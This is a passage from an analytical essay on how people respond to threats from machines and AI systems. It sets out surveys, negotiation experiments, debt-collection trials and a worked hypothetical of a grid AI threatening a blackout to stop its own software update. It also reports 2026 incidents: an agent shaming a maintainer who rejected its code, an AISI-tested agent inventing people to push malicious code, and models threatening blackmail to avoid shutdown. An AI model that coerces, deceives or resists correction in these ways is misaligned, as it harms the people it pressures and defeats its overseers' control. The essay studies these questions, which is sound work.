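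The two studies also involve different doubts about a threat. In the Estonia survey, the doubt is whether a human would carry out a suicidal threat, so giving the task to a machine can make the threat more credible. In a conventional conflict, an enemy may doubt that a distant country cares enough to fight. Putting that country's soldiers in danger reduces this doubt, so using machines instead can make the threat less credible.

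The speed of autonomous systems also led to escalation that players hadn't intended. The researchers add that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding human signals in a crisis, especially signals that someone wants to de-escalate. This is a problem for assurance, because a target gains less by backing down if the machine might mistake her retreating aircraft for an attacking one.

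RAND describes the report as exploratory, and a single wargame can't show how often any of this would happen. Players in a wargame also don't risk their lives or their countries.

### When a machine makes the demand itself

Governments or commanders make the threats in all of these studies, and machines carry them out. Respondents who believed that Russia's computer would launch a missile only had to believe that Putin had programmed it to launch and that it would work. They didn't have to believe that the computer wanted anything, so their answers are weak evidence of how people would treat a threat from an AI with aims of its own.

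No published experiment seems to have had an AI threaten people with a real loss and compared their responses with responses to the same threat from a human. The closest are experiments with virtual negotiators, which are computer characters that bargain with people and can show emotions. A negotiator that shows anger isn't necessarily making a threat, but its anger can suggest that it will walk away if it doesn't get more.

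*The Effect of Expression of Anger and Happiness in Computer Agents* (de Melo, Carnevale and Gratch, 2011) describes an experiment in which people negotiated over several issues with computer characters that expressed anger, happiness or neither, through text or facial expressions. The participants knew they were negotiating with a computer. A later study, *The Effect of Virtual Agent Warmth on Human-Agent Negotiation*, reports that the characters' emotions in this experiment affected both the process and the outcome. So people don't ignore anger just because they know it comes from a program.

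A program's emotional display can also matter more than its label. In *Shaping Cooperation between Humans and Agents with Emotion Expressions and Framing* (de Melo, Khooshabeh et al., 2018), participants played a cooperation game with characters controlled by either people or programs. When a character's emotions showed that it meant to compete, participants cooperated as little with the human-controlled characters as with the programs. They apparently took the sign of hostility seriously from both. But this doesn't show that they would give in to a threat, because they could protect themselves in this game by not cooperating, while someone facing a threat may have to give something up.

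Anger can also make people less willing to concede. *Interpersonal effects of expressed anger and sorrow in morally charged negotiation* (Dehghani, Carnevale and Gratch, 2014) found that people who saw a moral issue in what they were negotiating over conceded less to a counterpart whose face showed anger and more to one whose face showed sadness. The study did not compare human and machine counterparts. If people respond the same way to an AI, an angry threat could fail even when the target fully believes it, because she thinks giving in would be wrong.

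Researchers still disagree about how people respond to a forceful AI. According to *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026), some studies find that negotiations between humans, between humans and AI, and between AI systems have much in common, while others find important differences. The paper proposes having an AI agent with a fixed personality negotiate with people and with other AI systems, to test whether the agent's dominant behaviour provokes the same resistance from both.

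Common Dreams reports that in 2026 Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini play governments at war with each other in simulated conflicts. The models used nuclear weapons in 95% of the scenarios, and in three quarters of the games they threatened to use strategic nuclear weapons, which are designed for large-scale attacks. No human had to decide whether to believe these threats.

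In *Deal Me Maybe* (2026), researchers gave AI buyers different emotions and had them negotiate the price of a product with AI sellers. Sellers lowered their prices relatively steeply for angry buyers, but 87% of those negotiations ended in rejection and fewer than 1% in acceptance. With happy buyers, 29% ended in acceptance. The sellers were AI agents, so these results are a poor guide to how people would respond to the same anger.

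### Debt collectors that are machines

Debt collection gives better evidence about how people respond to a machine's demands when real money is at stake. Borrowers usually know that not paying can have consequences, though a call about a missed payment isn't necessarily a threat. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied calls to people who were late in repaying consumer loans, partly through a randomised experiment, and found that AI callers were substantially less effective than human callers.

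Replacing the AI with human callers six days after the missed payment closed much of the gap. But a year later, borrowers the AI had called first had still repaid 1% less of the original late payment than borrowers called only by humans. They were also more likely to miss later payments.

Choi and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because borrowers feel less bound by promises they make to an AI caller. The lender can presumably impose the same penalties whoever makes the call, so borrowers may find a machine's demand just as credible but comply less often because they feel less embarrassed about breaking a promise to a machine.

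Other field experiments had the opposite result. *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* reports two randomised experiments with a loan collection company, in which borrowers weren't told that the caller was an AI. The AI collected 49% to 94% more than human workers when it displayed an emotion that suited the situation. It also displayed the required emotions, both positive and negative, more accurately than the human workers.

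The two results could both be right if borrowers in the first study could tell that the caller was a machine. People might respond well to a persuasive voice but feel less obliged to pay once they know it is a machine's. However, the studies used different AI systems and compared them with different human callers, and either difference could explain the contrast. To measure the effect of telling borrowers that the caller is an AI, a lender would have to use the same AI for every call and tell only some of them.

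## Would people believe or dismiss threats from an alien-seeming AI?

Suppose an AI system that runs a region's power grid threatens to shut the grid down unless engineers cancel a planned software update. The engineers can't tell why. The system might be trying to keep something the update would erase, or following a rule about changing equipment in winter, or the threat might be a glitch.

An *alien-seeming* AI is one whose values people can't work out, including whether it values its own survival. With a human blackmailer, the engineers could assume that he wants money and would rather stay out of prison, and judge his threat accordingly. An AI can write fluent, friendly English and still be alien-seeming if nobody knows what it would give up to get its way.

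### Four pictures of the same machine

The engineers have to decide by Friday, so they will probably settle on some picture of what they are dealing with:

- a calculator that wants to survive, and knows that engineers would probably remove it after a blackout;
- a rule-follower that will shut the grid down if the update goes ahead, whatever the consequences, and will otherwise do nothing;
- an erratic system that might cause a blackout for reasons nobody can follow;
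- a faulty tool whose message means nothing, although the fault behind it could also cause a blackout.

By the condition for giving in, the engineers should cancel the update only if (*p* − *q*) × *H* is greater than *D*. Let the harm from a blackout, *H*, be 100, and let *D*, the cost of running the grid on outdated software, be 20. The chances in this table are illustrations, not measurements:

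| The engineers' picture | Chance of blackout if they refuse (*p*) | Chance if they comply (*q*) | (*p* − *q*) × *H* | Predicted response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | 0.15 | 0.02 | 13 | Refuse |
| Rule-follower | 0.90 | 0.02 | 88 | Cancel the update |
| Erratic system | 0.50 | 0.40 | 10 | Refuse, and try to disconnect it |
| Faulty tool | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | Ignore the demand and repair it |

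The calculator's threat looks like a bluff because it would lose its place on the grid if it caused a blackout. But if the update would erase it anyway, it would be no worse off for carrying out the threat. The engineers might then raise *p* to 0.50, in which case they should give in. To decide whether to believe an AI's threat, they therefore need to know whether it expects to survive a refusal, as well as whether it wants to survive.

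With an alien-seeming system, the engineers can't tell which of the four pictures is right. If they think all four are equally likely, the chance of a blackout is about 41% if they refuse and 14% if they comply. That makes (*p* − *q*) × *H* about 28, so they should cancel the update. The possibility that the system is a rule-follower contributes 22 of the 28. If they could rule that out and thought the other three equally likely, the total would drop to about 8 and they should refuse.

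With these numbers, people should give in if they think there is more than about a 15% chance that the system is a rule-follower. An alien-seeming AI could therefore get its way even if people think it probably won't carry out its threat, as long as they can't rule out that it will.

### People whom AI agents pressed in 2026

Few people have given first-hand accounts of being pressured by AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps on their own. As late as November 2026, Matias (2026) asked on the social network Mastodon whether anyone was collecting examples of agents used for harassment and intimidation. In two cases from that year, the people pressured have described what happened or spoken to reporters, and in both they refused to give in.

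In February, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python plotting library matplotlib, rejected a code change from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The project requires a human who understands any code that an AI helps write. The agent then published an article accusing Shambaugh of prejudice and insecurity. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh (2026) describes the article as an attempt to shame him into accepting the change.

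Shambaugh knew he was dealing with an AI. He found its anger "funny, almost endearing", but also wrote that "the appropriate emotional response is terror", because such agents could blackmail people who have something to hide. He didn't accept the code. SoylentNews' *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request* quotes from his public reply to the agent: "I will extend you grace and I hope you do the same."

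This incident is a weak test of whether people give in to an AI. Shambaugh explains in a second post that the developers later decided the change wasn't worth making anyway, so they lost nothing by refusing it. The agent also published its article before he could respond, so complying couldn't have prevented the harm. The article was closer to a punishment than a threat, although other maintainers could have taken it as a warning. About a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had a direct link to the agent's blog.

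The second case comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project during a test in July. It invented people to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

Reuters (2026) interviewed Sinan Can Demir, a student who had publicly warned that the code was malicious. The agent's replies made him wonder whether he was "wrongly accusing someone", but he checked with another AI system and stood by his warning. He said he had thought the agent was human "because it was clearly lying to me."

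The Mythos agent used false reassurance rather than threats. AISI warns that it saw only a few such events, under very specific conditions and with the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off. Neither case shows what people do when they know an AI is threatening them and refusing could have serious consequences for them.

People who refuse an AI's demands are also more likely to make it public than people who give in. Someone who pays an AI to keep an affair quiet, for example, will probably tell nobody. The published cases could therefore all be refusals even if most people gave in. The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected* quotes Shambaugh's own view that such an attack "would be effective today against the right person".

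### Why people might believe an AI more than a human

A person threatening to black out the grid might back down because he fears prison or because the engineers persuade him to stop. An AI that fears no loss and can't be persuaded would have neither reason to back down, and it may do things that no sensible person would. If the engineers believe this about the AI, they should think a blackout more likely than if a person had made the same threat.

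An AI's lack of fear makes its threats credible only if something else drives it to act. An AI that doesn't care what it loses might not care about the update either. But people seem able to imagine a machine pursuing something it doesn't need. In the survey that von Schenk and colleagues describe, people mostly doubted that machines need or desire money, but were more willing to agree that a programmed machine could behave as if it did.

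That survey didn't ask about survival, and some people may believe that AI systems fear being switched off. Shambaugh recalls tests at Anthropic in 2025 in which models threatened to expose extramarital affairs to avoid being shut down. Anthropic called those scenarios contrived and extremely unlikely. An engineer who remembers the tests may lean towards seeing the AI as a calculator. That view makes the threat less believable if the system could survive the update and more believable if it couldn't.

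Players in the game of chicken expected an AI to yield about as often as a human, so they didn't treat it as fearless. But the researchers had told them that the AI was being developed to respond to outcomes much as people do. Their answers are therefore weak evidence of how people would judge an alien-seeming AI whose values nobody can understand.

There is better evidence that people find a threat more believable when nobody can persuade the machine to drop it. In surveys, the British public thought a nuclear attack was more likely when a computer would launch it automatically, although Members of Parliament didn't. But the computer in those surveys didn't decide whether to attack. An AI that makes its threat in conversation seems more open to persuasion by the engineers.

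Real AI systems differ in how they respond to argument. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that AISI later investigated the July incident and found that Mythos 5 continued its attack even when told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. It often acknowledged that it could cause harm and went ahead anyway. When Anthropic replayed the incident from a particular point, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0–13% for three other models. MJ Rathbun, by contrast, published an apology, although The Decoder notes that it kept submitting code to other projects.

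An engineer who had read only about Mythos 5 would expect arguing with the AI to fail, but one who had read only about the apology might try it. People who have bargained with an LLM might also expect the AI to make concessions. In the Osaka experiment, GPT-5.4 refused low offers but then usually proposed that the human take more than half.

Unpredictability strengthens the argument less than it seems to, because it raises *q* as well as *p*, as automation did in the 2023 survey about Estonia. It is also hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can talk the machine out of its plan, since a machine that always carries out its announced plans is predictable once it announces them.

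An AI could choose its threats erratically but always carry them out. The engineers would then have good reason to believe Wednesday's message, but they would also have to expect another demand the following week. All of this gives them more reason to believe the AI is dangerous than to do what it wants.

### Why people might take it less seriously

The engineers could instead dismiss the message, reasoning that the AI was built to be helpful, doesn't mean what it writes, will back down if they hold firm, and can be switched off.

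Demir's reaction shows how strongly some people expect AI to behave well. "I didn't think that an AI could be capable of lying to real developers," he told Reuters. He decided that a person had written the agent's messages, rather than dismissing them. The grid engineers might likewise suspect that a hacker had taken over the system. They would then judge the AI's threat as they would any human blackmailer's.

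A human may be partly responsible for MJ Rathbun's article. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the agent's anonymous operator came forward and denied ordering the article or reading it before publication. But he had written the agent instructions that included "Don't stand down". It is hard to tell how much of the aggression came from him, and the engineers would have even less evidence by Friday.

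Not everyone expects AI to be helpful. Players who learned that ChatGPT was deciding for their partner expected it to be more selfish and less fair than a human, although ChatGPT tended to be generous.

The chicken experiments give some support to the idea that people would stand firm because they expect the AI to yield. Players who expected their partner to yield went ahead more often against an AI than against a human. But the AIs in those experiments made no threats, and a player who wrongly went ahead lost only the 20 points she would have got by yielding. A blackout can kill people who depend on medical equipment, so an engineer who would risk 20 points against a machine might not risk a hospital losing power.

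The claim that an AI doesn't mean what it writes can lead to opposite predictions about whether it will carry out a threat. Gizmodo described MJ Rathbun's article as an imitation of someone outraged. A system that only imitates anger might do nothing after a refusal. Denis Calderone, a security executive quoted in SC Media's *AI agents caught using social engineering in UK security tests*, thought the Mythos agent was neither good nor evil and did whatever would complete its objective. A system like that would, without any ill will, shut down the grid if a blackout served its objective.

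A human threat is usually empty if nobody means it, because someone has to decide to carry it out. A machine connected to the grid's switches might carry out a threat without any such decision. People could still dismiss its message out of habit when they ought to investigate it. The ultimatum experiments can't show how common this mistake is, because a program's offer in them had the same consequences whether or not the program meant anything by it.

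If the AI can be switched off, that is the best reason not to take its threat seriously. AISI stopped its tests and isolated the machines within about an hour of its security alert, but by then the agents had been acting outside their task for up to three days. According to The Decoder, MJ Rathbun's operator let the agent run for six days after the article appeared. Shambaugh points out that no company could have stopped agents like it, because they run on personal computers. On the grid, switching off the AI could itself cause the blackout unless the engineers can run the system by hand.

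### Giving in because it doesn't feel like an insult

People who see no intention behind a machine's demand may be more willing to meet it. Someone who pays a human blackmailer loses the money and has to live with letting him win. Some people would rather suffer the threatened harm than pay, just as some recipients in the ultimatum game would rather get nothing than accept an insulting offer. If people don't feel insulted by a machine's demand, giving in to it may hurt less.

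Let *A* be the anger and hurt pride the target would feel if she gave in. She should then comply only if (*p* − *q*) × *H* is greater than *D* + *A*. Suppose that complying makes a blackout 30 percentage points less likely, which is worth 30 to the engineers, and that *D* is 20. If a person made the threat and *A* was 15, *D* + *A* would be 35 and they would refuse. If the AI made an equally credible threat and *A* was only 3, the total would be 23 and they would give in.

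In Sanfey's experiment, people refused low offers from a computer far less often than the same offers from a person. The Members of Parliament also fit this explanation, since automation made them more willing to back down but didn't make the threat more credible to them. In their case, *A* might have been embarrassment in front of voters rather than anger.

However, a recipient who accepts $2 ends up $2 better off, while someone who gives in to a threat ends up worse off. People may resist a loss much harder than they resist a disappointing gain, even when they aren't angry with anyone. The refusal gap also didn't appear consistently. Treiman and colleagues found no clear difference between how people answered offers from an AI and from a human, and neither did the Osaka experiment when nobody would receive the model's earnings.

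People can also refuse for reasons other than anger. Participants who knew that their answers would train an AI refused more of its unfair offers. If the grid's AI learns from experience, cancelling the update could teach it that threats work, and the engineers might refuse for that reason alone. They might still refuse out of anger if they thought the company behind the AI would profit from the demand, since they would then have a person to blame.

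Anger also matters only when the decision is close. The engineers would give in whether *A* was 3 or 15 if complying saved them 88, as it does with the rule-follower, and would refuse either way if it saved them 10. Being seen as having little intent is therefore most likely to help a machine that makes modest demands backed by moderate threats. An agent that wanted a small payment to take down an embarrassing article might do better than a human blackmailer, although no experiment has tested this.

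Shambaugh's case shows that a lack of anger isn't enough to make someone give in to a threat. He seems to have been more amused than insulted, and he still refused. But he had nothing to gain by giving in, so he would have refused even if *A* were zero.

### Believing the threat and still not bargaining

Someone could fully believe an AI's threat and still never consider its demand if they saw the AI as a hazard rather than as someone to negotiate with. They might respond as people do to a cracked dam they expect to burst, by trying to fix the problem or moving out of danger.

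To bargain with the AI, the engineers must believe that it would cause the harm if they refused, notice if they complied, and then leave the grid alone. If they can't tell what it values, they have little basis for the last two beliefs. They can understand the danger much more easily, because they know what the AI controls.

Suppose that the engineers can disconnect the AI and run the grid by hand for a week, at a cost of 30. Let *r* be the chance that the attempt itself sets off the blackout. The expected cost of containing the AI is then 30 + *r* × 100:

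| The engineers' picture | Refuse and do nothing else | Comply | Disconnect it, if *r* is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | 15 | 22 | 30 |
| Rule-follower | 90 | 22 | 30 |
| Erratic system | 50 | 60 | 30 |
| Faulty tool | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| All four equally likely | 41 | 34 | 30 |

Disconnecting the erratic system is the best choice as long as *r* is below 20%, but when all four pictures seem equally likely, disconnecting is best only if *r* is below about 4%. Engineers who had practised running the grid by hand might accept that risk, while those who had never tried it might be better off cancelling the update and preparing to disconnect the AI later. With the rule-follower, complying once leads to a smaller loss than disconnecting it, but complying with two such demands would lead to a loss of about 44.

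The official responses to the incidents of 2026 look more like containment than bargaining. AISI isolated its machines and tightened its controls on internet access. Thubron reports in *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test* that American legislators from both parties proposed giving the government an AI "kill switch" after OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July.

These incidents don't show that people would refuse to bargain with an AI because it is an AI. The accounts mention no demands on AISI or the American government, so there was nothing to negotiate. Security teams also isolate machines when the intruder is human. Fear of a machine doesn't always make people want stronger defences. In the Estonia survey, automation didn't significantly increase support for military spending.

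Containment can also provoke the harm it is meant to prevent. A calculator that expected the engineers to disconnect it would have a reason to act first, which raises *r*. A faulty tool wouldn't react, and a rule-follower would react only if one of its rules covered disconnection. The engineers would need to know which of these they were facing, but they don't know that about an alien-seeming AI.

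The engineers can avoid this problem by making a blackout less harmful. If hospitals, water pumps and phone networks had their own power, *H* might fall from 100 to 20. Complying with the rule-follower would then reduce the expected harm by less than 18, but the engineers would lose 20 by cancelling the update, so they could refuse even if they were 90% sure of a blackout.
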